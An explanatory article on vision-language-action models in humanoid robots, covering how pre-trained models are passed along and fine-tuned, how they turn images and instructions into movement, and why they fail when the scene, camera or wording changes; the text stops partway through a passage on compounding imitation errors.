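# Vision-language-action models in humanoid robots, and their reuse outside the setting they were developed for

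## What is being reused when a humanoid robot is built on a pre-trained model?

A humanoid robot is shaped roughly like a human body, with a torso, a head that carries cameras, two arms ending in hands or grippers, and usually two legs, though some have wheels instead. Makers choose this shape because existing buildings suit it. Most car factories have passages and shelf heights sized for people, and rebuilding them for conventional automation often costs more than the automation itself. According to Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*, a Czech report on the car industry, this is the main reason carmakers want humanoids.

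A robot's policy is the software that chooses its next actions from what it senses. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy built as a large neural network. It takes in camera images, an instruction in ordinary words ("move the apple to the plate") and the robot's own state, such as its joint angles. It outputs a short run of movements, then repeats the process with new images. The engineering newsletter Construction Physics names Figure, Unitree, Physical Intelligence and the chip maker NVIDIA among the companies that use this design. On a humanoid, the output need not drive the motors directly. *HWAM* (Yang, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement on the LimX OLI humanoid, in which the high-level model supplies a reference motion and a faster whole-body controller follows it as closely as balance and contact allow.

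A humanoid maker can adapt a vision-language-action model that another company trained on other robots, in other rooms and for other tasks, instead of training one from scratch. Whether the adapted model behaves well depends on how much of its earlier learning still applies to the new robot and room, and on whether anyone is in a position to notice where it does not.

### Where humanoids stand in late 2026

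Estimates of humanoid robot shipments vary. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) cites the market researcher IDC, which put shipments at close to 25,000 in the first half of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) lists other counts for the same six months, ranging from 19,100 to over 30,000, and the highest covers Chinese vendors alone. IDC estimates that about 70% of the machines went to research laboratories, schools, exhibitions and government centres that collect training data. Around 30%, or some 7,500 robots on IDC's count, went into real-world work, up from about 16% in 2025.

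"Real-world work" covers both trials and routine production. The best-known trial took place at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where Figure 02 humanoids loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts over eleven months before Figure retired the robots. Centrum.cz points out that they did one operation throughout, in an area prepared and supervised for it. Agility Robotics' Digit is further along. The company says Digit has been in commercial use for nearly three years, and the robot has moved more than 100,000 totes (warehouse bins) at a GXO Logistics site in Georgia, which Sellers considers a small volume for a large distribution centre.

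In China, about a dozen Kuavo humanoids handle parts in ordinary production for the bearing maker ZhaoFeng Mechanical. According to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*, they succeed more than 98% of the time and take 35 to 40 seconds for a loading cycle that takes a skilled worker about 15. At that pace, the 60,000 parts they handled in their first year would take about 600 hours, so the reported 1,000 hours of runtime is probably the total for the whole group, a light load for a dozen machines.

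GXO and Apptronik aim to roll out up to 1,000 Apollo humanoids over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). The consultancy Gartner, which Sellers also cites, predicts that through 2028 fewer than 20 companies will bring humanoids into production use in manufacturing or supply chains.

All these figures count machines regardless of their software, so they do not show how many humanoids run another company's model. NVIDIA lists 1X, Agility and NEURA Robotics among the firms adopting parts of its GR00T humanoid platform, but the parts it names are tools for recording, simulation and integration, which a firm can use without running NVIDIA's model.

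### Why makers start from someone else's model

The main reason for building on a pre-trained model is that robot data is scarce. Language models learn from text that people had already written for other purposes, but no comparable stock of robot movements exists. To make each recording, called a demonstration, a person typically wears a headset and steers the robot through the task while a computer logs the images, joint positions and commands. According to the survey *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), real attempts take time, equipment, energy and often human effort to supervise the robot and reset the scene. A failed attempt may also damage an object or leave the robot in a position from which it cannot continue.

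The resulting collections are small. Even DROID, a large public dataset of robot manipulation, has only about 350 hours of footage according to NVIDIA, or about two weeks played continuously. Its roughly 76,000 demonstrations come from 564 scenes in 52 buildings.

Developers get round the shortage by splitting training into two stages. In pre-training, a company trains a base model on as much varied data as it can gather. In fine-tuning, the same company or another trains that model further on a much smaller set of demonstrations for a given robot or task. To pre-train GR00T N1.7, its open VLA for humanoids, NVIDIA (2026) used 20,854 hours of video from cameras worn by people at work and at home. The previous version used a few thousand hours of data from remotely operated robots. In NVIDIA's own results for dexterous handling, average task completion more than doubled when the amount of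 such video rose from 1,000 to 20,000 hours. A later NVIDIA post says the whole pre-training set contains about 32,000 hours of real robot and human data and about 8,000 hours of simulation.

The adapter's share is tiny compared with those totals. NVIDIA collected 400 demonstrations over several sessions for a simulated tutorial task, moving an apple from a shelf to a plate, and a small firm can collect that many.

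### One chain, from a general model to a robot

GR00T N1.7 is itself built on a chain of earlier models, starting with Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct from Alibaba's Qwen team. This is a vision-language model (VLM), a network trained on images and text that answers in text. NVIDIA trained it further to answer questions about physical scenes, producing *Cosmos-Reason2-2B*, which also outputs text. Its model card (the data sheet a developer publishes with a model) lists eleven added datasets, including recordings of people doing skilled activities, tests of intuitive physics and, since March 2026, driving data.

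In NVIDIA's own comparison, Qwen's model scored an average of 42.07 on NVIDIA's robotics questions, and NVIDIA's version scored 45.52. The gain was larger on a warehouse test, where the score rose from 36.63 to 64.14. Most of the measured robotics ability therefore came from the Qwen model, and NVIDIA's version probably also inherited gaps from Qwen's training data.

In April 2026 NVIDIA released GR00T N1.7, which combines Cosmos-Reason2-2B with a second network that produces movement. NVIDIA validated it on the Unitree G1 humanoid, AGIBot's Genie 1 and a pair of fixed arms called YAM.

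The next link is a copy fine-tuned for one job. NVIDIA's *GR00T-N1.7-ApplePnP-V1* (2026) is one such copy for a humanoid. Here NVIDIA did the work that would normally fall to an integrator, the company that builds a base model into a robot for a particular use. The developers recorded 402 demonstrations of one apple pick-and-place task on a Unitree G1, fine-tuned the model on them, and evaluated it on the same task on a physical G1. The model card describes the evaluation but doesn't give a success rate.

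The last link is the robot at work. Some buyers will receive the earlier links already installed. The Agile ONE SN, a humanoid due in early 2027, ships with the GR00T platform set up (NDTV Profit, 2026).

The model is passed down this chain more easily than knowledge about the system. Qwen's developers know which images and text they used, but nothing about the robot. NVIDIA knows what went into GR00T N1.7, but the model card, as reposted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives only the number of pre-training datasets (13) and not their names, though NVIDIA names some of the sources elsewhere. An integrator can tell from the card that the data came from people, robots and simulation, but not whether it included, for example, a robot handing a cup to someone with a tremor. The integrator knows its own demonstrations, camera positions and controller settings. The operator knows the building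 and the people in it, but usually has none of the information held by the others.

Each further copy of a model can come with less information about how it was trained and tested. Hugging Face counts 71 fine-tuned versions of GR00T N1.7, and one of them, Robocurve's *GR00T N1.7* (2026), adapts the model to the fixed YAM arms. Robocurve lists the exact software versions, the number of processors and the training time as unknown, and its team reconstructed the model card afterwards from leftover files. The team tested only how closely predicted movements matched recorded ones and gives no success rate from a real robot. Anyone who builds on this version reuses its parameters without this information.

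### Seven things that can change

Each link adds its own circumstances, which together form the development context: the robots, cameras, places, tasks, instructions and people for which developers trained and tested a model. This context has seven parts, and an invented example shows how each can change.

Suppose a company downloads a VLA with open weights, meaning that anyone may copy its trained parameters. The company fine-tunes the model to clear tables with one humanoid in its laboratory, and the robot does well there. An integrator then installs the same fine-tuned model in a taller humanoid in a care home kitchen. This example is fictional, including the details given below.

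| Part of the context | Laboratory | Care-home kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Body | A humanoid 1.3 m tall | Another make, 1.7 m tall, with longer arms and different hands |
| Cameras | Head camera at 1.2 m, even light | Head camera 40 cm higher, steam and window glare |
| Control interface | Joint targets for one whole-body controller | Another maker's controller, which balances differently |
| Places | One room with a dry, level floor | A narrow kitchen with a wet floor and a hot hob |
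| Objects and tasks | Empty plates and plastic cups; clear everything | Half-full teacups, pill pots, a hearing aid in a napkin; clear only what people have finished with |
| Instructions | "Clear the table", typed by an engineer | Spoken requests from staff and residents, some of them vague |
| People nearby | Engineers who keep their distance | Residents with walking frames, one of whom reaches for her cup |

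A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use, and every row of the table contains at least one. A change in the control interface is the easiest to overlook because it isn't visible to someone in the kitchen. In its apple tutorial, NVIDIA advises developers to choose the whole-body controller before recording any data. While a person steers the robot, the control software computes the joint targets that later become the training signal, so a different controller produces different training data for the same motion. A model can therefore learn patterns specific to one controller and then send its commands to another.

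It helps to keep a changed place apart from a changed body and a changed purpose, because they go wrong in different ways.

When only the place changes, a given command still moves the robot as before, and the problems come from unfamiliar images and objects. City News Service reports that success above 95% is feasible for Kuavo humanoids in the laboratory, but at ZhaoFeng, oil on the floor, shifting light and people walking about meant that the developers had to keep refining their datasets with examples from the production line. Homes vary more than factories. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports Figure's own test of its humanoids in 30 unfamiliar homes, where they completed only 56% of whole tasks such as folding towels and making beds. A version trained without Figure's dataset of human behaviour completed 9%, so the broad pre-training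 data evidently helped a great deal.

The same commands have different effects on a different embodiment (a robot's body, including its joints, hands, sensors and control interface). Even when the scene looks the same, the same joint angles put the hand somewhere else. Gao and colleagues note that a motion that suits one arm may be impossible for another. Robocurve rules out using its model with any other robot or camera rig unless the user fine-tunes the model again.

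When a model is reused for a new purpose, the images and movements can stay the same while what counts as a mistake changes. Pulling a plate away is a success on the laboratory table, but in the care home it may take dinner from someone who eats slowly. Developers already adapt a single base model for very different purposes. NVIDIA's *GR00T-H-N1.7* adapts the model behind the apple task for research on surgical robots and robotic ultrasound, and NVIDIA states that it is not for patient care. *Forrester predicts cautious surge in humanoid robots* (Mitchell, 2026) summarises Forrester research reporting that Sengkang Community Hospital in Singapore uses a humanoid called Dexie to support dementia care in several languages. Dexie's work centres on interacting with patients, not on handling crockery.

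The care-home installation changes the robot's location, body and purpose at once, and Gao and colleagues warn that simultaneous changes make it hard to identify what needs adapting. If the taller robot knocks over a cup on its first morning, the cause could be the longer arm, the higher camera, the glare or the new controller. The training records that would help the kitchen manager narrow down the cause are spread across several other companies.

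## How does the model turn images and an instruction into movement?

The glare, the higher camera, the longer arm and the new controller each affect the system at a different point between camera and motor. In most vision-language-action models, software first turns the camera images, the instruction and the joint angles into lists of numbers. A neural network then combines these lists to produce the movements.

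### From a camera frame to a run of movements

Suppose the care-home robot stands at a table with a half-full teacup, and its model works like π0, from the company Physical Intelligence. *π0* (Black, Brown, Driess and colleagues, 2024) reports tests on fixed and wheeled arms, but humanoid models follow much the same steps.

Software first shrinks each camera image to 224 by 224 pixels and cuts it into 256 square patches. Each patch is 14 pixels wide and contains 588 colour values, three for each pixel. A neural network called an image encoder then turns each patch into a vector, a list of a thousand or more numbers that represents what the patch shows. Shrinking the image can remove fine detail. If the image covers 1.2 m of table, one pixel covers about 5 mm, so a hearing aid is roughly six pixels long. Some newer models are less restrictive. The one in NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.6* (2025) accepts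 images at different resolutions and in their original proportions.

During training, the model also comes to depend on the camera's position, although developers usually don't give it the camera's height. With a head camera at 1.2 m, it learns that a cup in the lower middle of the picture goes with a certain reach. If the camera is then mounted 40 cm higher, the same cup appears in another part of the picture and from a steeper angle, but the model still links picture to reach as it did at 1.2 m.

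Software converts the instruction in a similar way. It splits "clear the table" into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a learned vector for each. Because the underlying vision-language model was trained on large amounts of text and captioned images, "mug" and "cup" have similar vectors, and a robot can often follow a word that no demonstration used. But the model learns which movements an instruction calls for mostly from the demonstrations. If every recording labelled "clear the table" ended with an empty table, the model has learned to remove everything, including a cup that someone is still using.

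The third input is the robot's own state. *A Comprehensive Review of Generative Physical Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists sensor values, gripper positions and joint angles among the readings that humanoid models encode as tokens. What each number means depends on the body, so the third value might describe an elbow on one robot and a wrist on another. GR00T therefore uses separate encoding layers for each body, which convert its readings into a common internal format, according to Exame's *Como funcionam os dois cérebros dos robôs humanoides da Nvidia* (2026). Somebody has to train such a layer for the 1.7 m robot before the rest of the network can use its joint readings.

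A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, then combines all these vectors. For each pair of vectors *i* and *j* it computes a score s_ij for how relevant *j* is to *i*, and converts the scores into weights:

w_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

The network updates vector *i* with a mix of the others in those proportions, and repeats this over many layers. By the end, the vector for "table" contains information from the patches that show plates and cups. The weights for each vector add up to one, so the network always mixes in something, even when nothing in the picture matches the instruction well.

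The last part of the network outputs an action chunk, a table of future actions with one row for each moment and one column for each joint or other controlled quantity. In GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA maps these columns to the robot's degrees of freedom, the separate ways it can move. π0's chunk has 50 rows, or one second of movement on a robot that takes 50 commands a second.

The model outputs actions in chunks partly because it runs slowly. A robot that needs a command every 20 milliseconds can't wait for a three-billion-parameter model to run before each one. Planning several moments together also makes the movement smoother. The robot normally carries out only the first part of a chunk before switching to a new one based on newer images, which engineers call receding-horizon control. On π0's faster robots, Black and colleagues replaced the chunk after 25 actions, or half a second.

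During that half second, new images have no effect on the arm. If the resident starts reaching for her cup just after the camera takes its picture, and her hand moves at one metre per second, it travels 50 cm before the robot's movement can change in response. On the Unitree G1, NVIDIA shortens the wait by computing the next chunk while the current one is still running. This technique, called real-time chunking, keeps the actions the robot will carry out during the computation fixed and generates later ones that follow smoothly. This removes the pauses between chunks, but the robot still can't start reacting until the computation ends.

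The action chunk also reproduces the pace and habits of the operator who steered the robot during the demonstrations. If the operator habitually swept the arm quickly across an empty laboratory table, the model is trained on that sweep as the correct movement.

### Actions as words

The first well-known VLAs produced movement the way a language model produces text. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown, Carbajal and colleagues, 2023) trained vision-language models from Google to answer a question about a picture with a string of numbers describing a robot arm's next movement. Each number stood for one of 256 equal intervals, or bins. *OpenVLA* (Kim, Pertsch, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2024) describes an open model with seven billion parameters that works similarly. Its developers reassigned the 256 least-used tokens in the language model's vocabulary to represent movements. Neither team used a humanoid.

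This approach was attractive because it required almost no changes to the language model. The model was still trained to predict the next token, and it kept much of what it had learned from web images and text. RT-2 could follow some instructions about objects that weren't in its robot data.

Bins limit precision, however. RT-2 and OpenVLA output changes in the position of the hand, but the arithmetic is easier to follow for a single joint. Suppose a shoulder joint has a range of 3.0 radians (about 172 degrees). Dividing it into 256 bins gives

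3.0 / 256 ≈ 0.0117 radians per bin,

and at the end of an arm 0.6 m long, one bin corresponds to 0.0117 × 0.6 m, or about 7 mm. If the software always picks the middle of the bin, the rounding error is at most half of that, though errors from several joints can add up. That is good enough to pick up a cup but poor for pushing a plug into a socket.

Speed is the bigger problem, because a language model outputs one token at a time and each token needs another pass through the network. One action with seven numbers takes seven passes. A chunk of 50 such actions would take 350, and a chunk of the same length for a humanoid with 30 joints would take 1,500. OpenVLA produced about six actions a second on a powerful desktop graphics card, and the largest version of RT-2 produced one to three. Later methods compress a whole chunk into far fewer tokens, which is why developers still use tokens in training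 even where they no longer use them to run the robot.

The bins also reflect the setting in which the model was developed. OpenVLA sets the ends of the range from its training data, leaving out the most extreme 1% of movements at either end. A token therefore specifies a physical movement only when combined with that range, and the model can't output a movement larger than the last bin allows. The same token, such as bin 200, produces a different movement on a robot with a different range.

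### Flow matching

Flow matching works without bins. The model starts with a chunk of random numbers and shifts them in a few steps until they form a plausible movement. It changes all rows and columns together, so the number of passes through the network doesn't grow with the number of joints.

To train it, developers take a recorded action *a* and random noise *ε* of the same size, and pick a number *τ* between 0 and 1. They mix the two:

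x = τa + (1 − τ)ε

The mixture x is pure noise ε at τ = 0 and the recorded action a at τ = 1. As τ increases, x moves in a straight line from ε to a, in the direction a − ε. The network receives x, τ and the encoded images, instruction and joint state, and predicts a − ε. Training reduces the squared difference between this prediction and the true value.

If a joint's recorded target is 0.8 radians, the noise is −0.4 and τ is 0.25, the mixture is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × (−0.4) = −0.1. The correct prediction is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. Following it from −0.1 for the remaining 0.75 of the way gives −0.1 + 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.8, the recorded target.

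In the kitchen, the software has no recorded action to aim for. It draws fresh noise *x*, then repeatedly runs the network to get a direction *v* and takes a small step along it. π0 takes ten steps, each replacing *x* with *x* + 0.1*v*. If *x* started at −0.4 and the network predicted 1.2 at every step, the joint would again end at 0.8. In practice the prediction changes a little from step to step, so the path bends.

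Flow matching works better than predicting the movement directly when a task has more than one good solution. Suppose a teapot stands between the robot's hand and the cup. Half of the demonstrations go round it on the left (call this −1) and half on the right (+1). A network trained to output a single answer with the smallest squared error would output the average, 0, and the robot would hit the teapot. With flow matching, noise that starts below zero ends up near −1 and noise that starts above zero ends up near +1. The average still influences the first steps, but as x gets closer to one group of demonstrations, that group dominates the prediction.

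The same picture and instruction can therefore produce different movements on different runs. A tester who sees the robot move safely past the teapot on the left has learned little about whether the path on the right is safe.

π0 divides the work between two sets of parameters. The vision-language part has about three billion and runs once per chunk. A smaller "action expert" of about 300 million runs ten times and reuses the results of the larger part. Black and colleagues measured 73 milliseconds for the whole computation on a desktop graphics card with three cameras.

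Its successor, π0.5 (Physical Intelligence, 2025), combines tokens with flow matching. In the first stage of training, the model learns actions as compressed tokens alongside text, which is efficient on large mixed datasets. In the second stage, the developers add an action expert that uses flow matching to produce movements when the robot runs. π0.5 can also output a subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate", and then generate a matching chunk of actions. Physical Intelligence ran it in unfamiliar homes on two-armed wheeled robots, which don't need to balance. In the first training stage, 97.6% of the examples came from sources other than such robots doing household tasks, including other robots and web data.

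Flow matching improves precision, but the output still depends on the training robot. Developers use statistics from the training recordings to scale every column of the data to a standard range, and the software reverses the scaling before it sends commands to the robot. If the software uses the old statistics on a new robot, it can convert a correct prediction into the wrong joint angle.

### How the chunk reaches the motors

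A fixed arm can follow a chunk more or less directly, but a humanoid also has to keep its balance. When it reaches for a cup, its centre of mass moves forward, and it falls unless its hips or feet compensate. If a foot slips, the correction can't wait half a second for the next chunk. The chunk therefore usually serves as a target for a whole-body controller, as on the LimX OLI humanoid that Yang and colleagues used.

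These controllers come in two main kinds. One kind solves an optimisation problem hundreds of times a second to find the joint accelerations and contact forces that come closest to the target movement without making the feet slip or exceeding what the motors can do. It requires a model of the robot's masses and an estimate of the friction under its feet. The other kind is a small network trained by trial and error in simulation, where developers vary the friction, add mass to the simulated robot and give it random pushes. Many robots combine the two, for example with a learned controller for the legs and calculated positions for the arms.

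Both involve assumptions about the floor and the load. If developers simulated a range of friction that covered dry concrete and carpet, a wet kitchen floor may be outside that range. The controller would then make corrections suited to a floor with more grip.

Below the controller, each motor has a simple loop of its own that runs faster still. A common form is

torque = k_p (q_target − q) − k_d q̇

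where q is the joint's angle, q̇ its speed, and k_p and k_d are constants that set stiffness and damping. Suppose k_p is 100 newton-metres per radian. A stationary joint that is 0.05 radians short of its target gets 5 newton-metres. If the resident's forearm blocks the arm 0.3 radians short, the formula gives 30 newton-metres, or about 50 newtons at the end of a 0.6 m arm. The arm pushes harder the further it is from its target, unless someone has set a limit, because the formula treats a forearm in the way like any other error in position.

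Most whole-body controllers receive neither camera images of the table nor the instruction, so they can keep the robot upright while it picks up the wrong cup. The VLA also depends on the controller, because its action chunks are suited to the delays and stiffness of the controller used during the demonstrations.

### A slow model above a fast one

Developers often describe a robot's software as a slow system that reasons and a fast one that controls movement. They use this description for two different designs, one of which is a single model with a large part and a small part, like π0. Exame describes GR00T N1.7 this way, with a vision-language model that interprets the scene and a diffusion transformer that produces the motor commands. A diffusion transformer is a network that refines noise into movement, much as flow matching does. NVIDIA calls the slow system "System 2" and the fast one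 "System 1", labels it borrowed from psychology.

The other design uses two separate models. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced one example, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, in July. Its reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, is a vision-language model that talks with people, breaks a request into steps, passes the steps to a VLA and tracks progress until the task is complete. It can manage tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions.

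The VLA, called Gemini Robotics 2, turns images and language into motor control. Earlier versions moved only a humanoid's upper body, for work at a table. The new one controls the whole body of Apptronik's Apollo 2, including hands with 22 degrees of freedom each. In one demonstration, the robot is told to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf. It walks to a table, picks up the can, takes a few steps to the shelves and puts the can in the bin. Parada gives no success rate for this task and no control rate, and doesn't explain how the VLA shares the work of balancing with any lower-level controller.

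A third model, Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, is a smaller VLA that runs on the robot, for places where a network connection is slow or missing. This suggests that the larger models normally run on computers elsewhere, though the announcement doesn't say so. Anyone can try the reasoning model through Google's developer tools, but only early-access partners can use the two VLAs.

The fast model is needed because a large general model alone can take too long to choose each action. *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026) reports NVIDIA research from October in which OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Astra, working through agent software, completed 74.8% of the tasks in a simulated robot benchmark. Astra beat several specialised robot models but took an average of 18.56 seconds for each action. That delay is acceptable in a simulated kitchen, but in a real one a drink could spill before the robot responded.

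A reasoning model helps when it only supervises the action model. NVIDIA combined one with its GR00T 2 action model to assemble toys from scattered parts, apparently using robot arms rather than a humanoid. The reasoning model checked progress and could respond when a part fell. *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* (2026), a Russian report on the launch, gives 97 or 98 successes out of 100 for each of three toys, compared with 71 to 84 for the action model alone. Supervision also slows the robots. When they sorted waste, they waited more than seven seconds on average between the reasoning model's decisions, according to Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026).

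Performance also depends on how the two models communicate. If the slow model passes down only the words "pick up the cup", then anything else it inferred from the scene, such as that the resident is still drinking, doesn't reach the model that moves the arm. When NVIDIA had its reasoning model mark the grasp point and destination on the image, success in short pick-and-place tasks rose from 40% to 92% on the YAM arms and from 30% to 70% on a two-handed robot called Dexter. An integrator who replaces the reasoning model therefore changes the instructions that the VLA receives, even if users say the same thing as before.

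### Predicting the scene together with the movement

A standard VLA outputs only actions, while a world action model also predicts what the cameras will show as the robot carries out those actions. NVIDIA introduced GR00T 2, its first GR00T model of this type, at a robotics conference in Austin on 9 November 2026. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) explains that GR00T 2 builds on NVIDIA's Cosmos family of models.

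GR00T 2 takes in the latest camera frames, a written instruction and the robot's state. A single diffusion transformer then generates a sequence of future images together with the movements that lead to them. In 易's example, when a robot is about to push a part into a slot, the model predicts both the path of the arm and what happens when the part touches the slot. Small modules for each type of robot convert the shared output into motor commands.

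The main benefit of predicting images is that the model can learn from ordinary video. A video of a person washing up contains no motor commands, so a model that learns only to predict commands can't use it directly. But each clip shows what the scene looks like a second later, so a model that predicts images can learn from it how cups tip and cloth folds. It needs robot recordings mainly to connect those events with the movement of the robot's joints.

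| Training data for GR00T 2 | Hours | Share of total | What the recordings contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video from cameras on people's heads as they work | 402,730 | 92% | Human hands and what they do to objects |
| Demonstrations with handheld grippers | 10,184 | 2% | A person moving a robot-style gripper by hand |
| Remotely operated robots | 23,500 | 5% | A robot's images with its actual movements |

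The hours come from Infobae, and the shares are calculated from them. The human video would take 46 years to watch without a break and is about 19 times as long as the main human dataset for GR00T N1.7. The robot recordings come from the Unitree G1 humanoid, YAM and Franka arms, and two makes of robotic hand. *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* doesn't break down the hours by robot type, so the G1's share could be large or very small.

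NVIDIA tested how much the human video contributes, using 72 tasks with the Dexter robot. The average result on the real robot rose from 50% with no human video to 70% with the full set. 易 describes these figures as progress through the tasks, while the Russian report describes them as the success rate, which would be a stricter measure. The gain is substantial either way, but NVIDIA ran the test itself, on a robot that doesn't have to balance.

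The makeup of the training data also affects what the model predicts in a care home. More than nine-tenths of the data shows people at work from their own point of view, with steady hands and a clear purpose. It probably includes much less footage of someone with a tremor reaching past a robot for her tea. For such a scene, the model may predict images of the cup lifting cleanly without disturbing anything else on the table, because that is what usually follows in the recordings.

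Generating images takes a lot of computing. Cosmos 3, a recent model in NVIDIA's Cosmos family, generates both video and actions. Its smaller version has 16 billion parameters and is designed for workstations. For humanoids, NVIDIA made a smaller version of GR00T 2, called Turbo, which runs on the Jetson Thor computer inside a Unitree G1. Turbo takes about 124 milliseconds to make each prediction, which a high-frequency whole-body controller then executes.

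At 124 milliseconds per prediction, the robot can make at most eight predictions a second. A hand moving at one metre per second travels 12 cm during each prediction, and farther before the robot changes course, because the cameras, the controller and the arm's momentum add delay. This is fast enough for picking up cups. In NVIDIA's trials, a humanoid running Turbo cleared a table in 93% of attempts and served popcorn in every trial. It did much worse when the task also required its legs. Infobae reports that a humanoid wiping up liquid with a towel under its foot succeeded less than half the time.

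Jim Fan, NVIDIA's director of robotics, promised to release the weights of GR00T 2 and Turbo in December 2026, but as of early December they do not appear to be out. NVIDIA's press release of 1 December lists GR00T 2 among its open models, but *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington, including Nemotron 4 Super*, a Tom's Hardware article on the same announcements, says that nobody can verify NVIDIA's claims for the new models until they are released. In mid-November NVIDIA had not yet named a licence, according to Maldonado (2026) in *Nvidia abre el software de GR00T 2 para robots en diciembre*. Until it does, integrators can't tell whether they may use the model in commercial robots. NVIDIA has already released 100,000 hours of the human video under a licence that allows commercial use.

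### Why an unfamiliar scene still produces a normal-looking movement

None of these designs includes a signal that a scene is unlike the training data. If a VLA trained without images of hobs is given one, it still outputs a chunk with the usual number of rows and columns, and nothing in the chunk indicates that the scene is unfamiliar.

The probabilities that come with action tokens show which bin the model favours over the others. They can look like a measure of confidence, but they don't show whether the model has any basis for choosing. The formula that produces them, which the transformer also uses for its weights, depends only on the differences between scores. If two bins have scores of 4 and 1 and the rest are negligible, their probabilities are 95% and 5%. If steam on the lens lowers every score by 10, the two bins score −6 and −9, but their probabilities are still 95% and 5%.

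Flow matching doesn't even provide that number. It always produces a movement, because the software takes a fixed number of steps and then stops. An integrator could run the model several times from different noise and compare the results, though this takes more computing. A wide spread might indicate an unfamiliar scene, but it also occurs in front of the teapot, where left and right are both fine. The runs can also agree closely on a wrong movement, for instance when the higher camera shifts every estimate of the cup's position in the same direction.

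World action models offer a better starting point for detecting errors, since the software can compare the predicted images with what the cameras show a moment later. If the model predicted a cup in the hand and the camera shows a cup on its side, something has gone wrong. Someone still has to build the comparison and decide how large a difference should stop the robot, and the comparison detects the error only after the tea has spilled. Small errors can also go unnoticed. Infobae lists a screw left half turned among the subtle mistakes that GR00T 2 sometimes misses.

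The whole-body controller makes the problem harder to spot from outside. It smooths the commands and keeps the robot balanced whatever the target is, so the robot can move as smoothly on a badly wrong chunk of actions as on a good one, with no trembling or hesitation to warn the kitchen staff.

Google puts its check for uncertainty in the slow model. The ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark tests whether this model, the reasoning agent, can predict that a task is impossible and ask a person for help when it is unsure. Parada reports no equivalent test for the VLA, so a robot that correctly judges it can clear the table may still misjudge where the cup is.

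## Why does a model do worse when the scene, the camera or the wording changes?

A vision-language-action model is trained to match recorded movements, so it can use any feature of the input that helps predict them. In demonstrations from one laboratory, the position of the cup and the meaning of the request help, but so do the camera angle, the usual place of the plates and the operator's preferred order of work. Those last three can all change when the robot moves to a care home.

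As a result, the model may rely on incidental features of the training scenes, and the instruction may have little effect on its actions. Its small errors may also carry the robot into situations that no demonstration covers.

### Shortcuts in the training scenes

A shortcut is a feature that goes with the right movement in the training data but not necessarily elsewhere. Suppose the plates were on the left half of the table in every demonstration. A network could learn to find a plate and reach for it, or just to reach left. Both fit the recordings about equally well, so the training error doesn't show which it has learned.

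*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on altered versions of LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm that many developers use to compare models. One task is to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers swapped the bottle for alphabet soup, the model picked up the soup. When they took the bottle away, the arm grasped at the air where it normally stood. OpenVLA and π0 failed every time the target was moved more than 0.2 units (probably metres) from its usual place. The newer π0.5 sometimes succeeded with the target up to about 0.4 units away.

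A model can also learn a shortcut that ties an object to an action. Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) showed this on a physical arm in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*. They recorded 16 demonstrations of turning a carrot by 90 degrees and 16 of moving a banana back by 5 cm, fine-tuned π0.5 on them, and then told it to turn the banana. In most attempts, π0.5 went to the banana but moved it back, as in the demonstrations.

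Across four scenarios of this kind, π0.5 scored 95.8% on the familiar pairs and 38.2% on the swapped ones. Each attempt could earn one point for the right object, one for the right action and one for finishing the task. A robot that got only the object right would score 33%, and π0.5 did little better than that on the swapped pairs. NVIDIA's 402 apple demonstrations also pair one object with one action, so a model trained on them could learn the same shortcut.

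### Instructions that make little difference

Write *o* for what the robot senses, *ℓ* for the instruction and *a* for the movement. The model should learn p(a | o, ℓ), the probability of each movement given both the scene and the words. But if every training scene came with only one instruction, then throughout the training data

p(a | o, ℓ) = p(a | o),

and a network that ignores the words can reach the same training error as one that uses them. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, a report on Physical Intelligence's successor to π0.5, describe the practical result. If the robot always does the same thing in a given scene, the model often disregards the instruction there and copies the usual behaviour.

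Zhou and colleagues replaced the salad dressing instruction with "xxx", and the arm made nearly the same movement as before. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a blank instruction to OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA. Its success rate hardly changed on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks and fell substantially only on the group with long, multi-step tasks. They then changed requests such as "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce", with both items in the scene. The success rate dropped almost to zero, because the model tended to still go for the original object.

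This makes good scores on reworded instructions hard to interpret, because a model will pass whether it responds correctly to the new wording or ignores wording altogether. In the care home, a tester could try twenty ways of saying "clear the table" and see them all succeed, then find that "leave the teacup" has no effect. Giving the robot two different instructions in front of the same table is more informative.

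### How small errors build up

A robot's own errors can cause a distribution shift, even if nobody moves the camera or the furniture. Demonstrations mostly show what skilled operators do from the positions they get into. If the robot's hand finishes a chunk of actions 2 cm too far to the right, the next image is slightly less like the training data. The model's next prediction is then less reliable, and the hand may drift further.

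Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell put a limit on the damage in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Suppose a task has T steps, each bad step costs at most 1, and the copied policy errs with probability ε per step in the situations that the expert meets. They proved that

J(copy) ≤ J(expert) + εT²,

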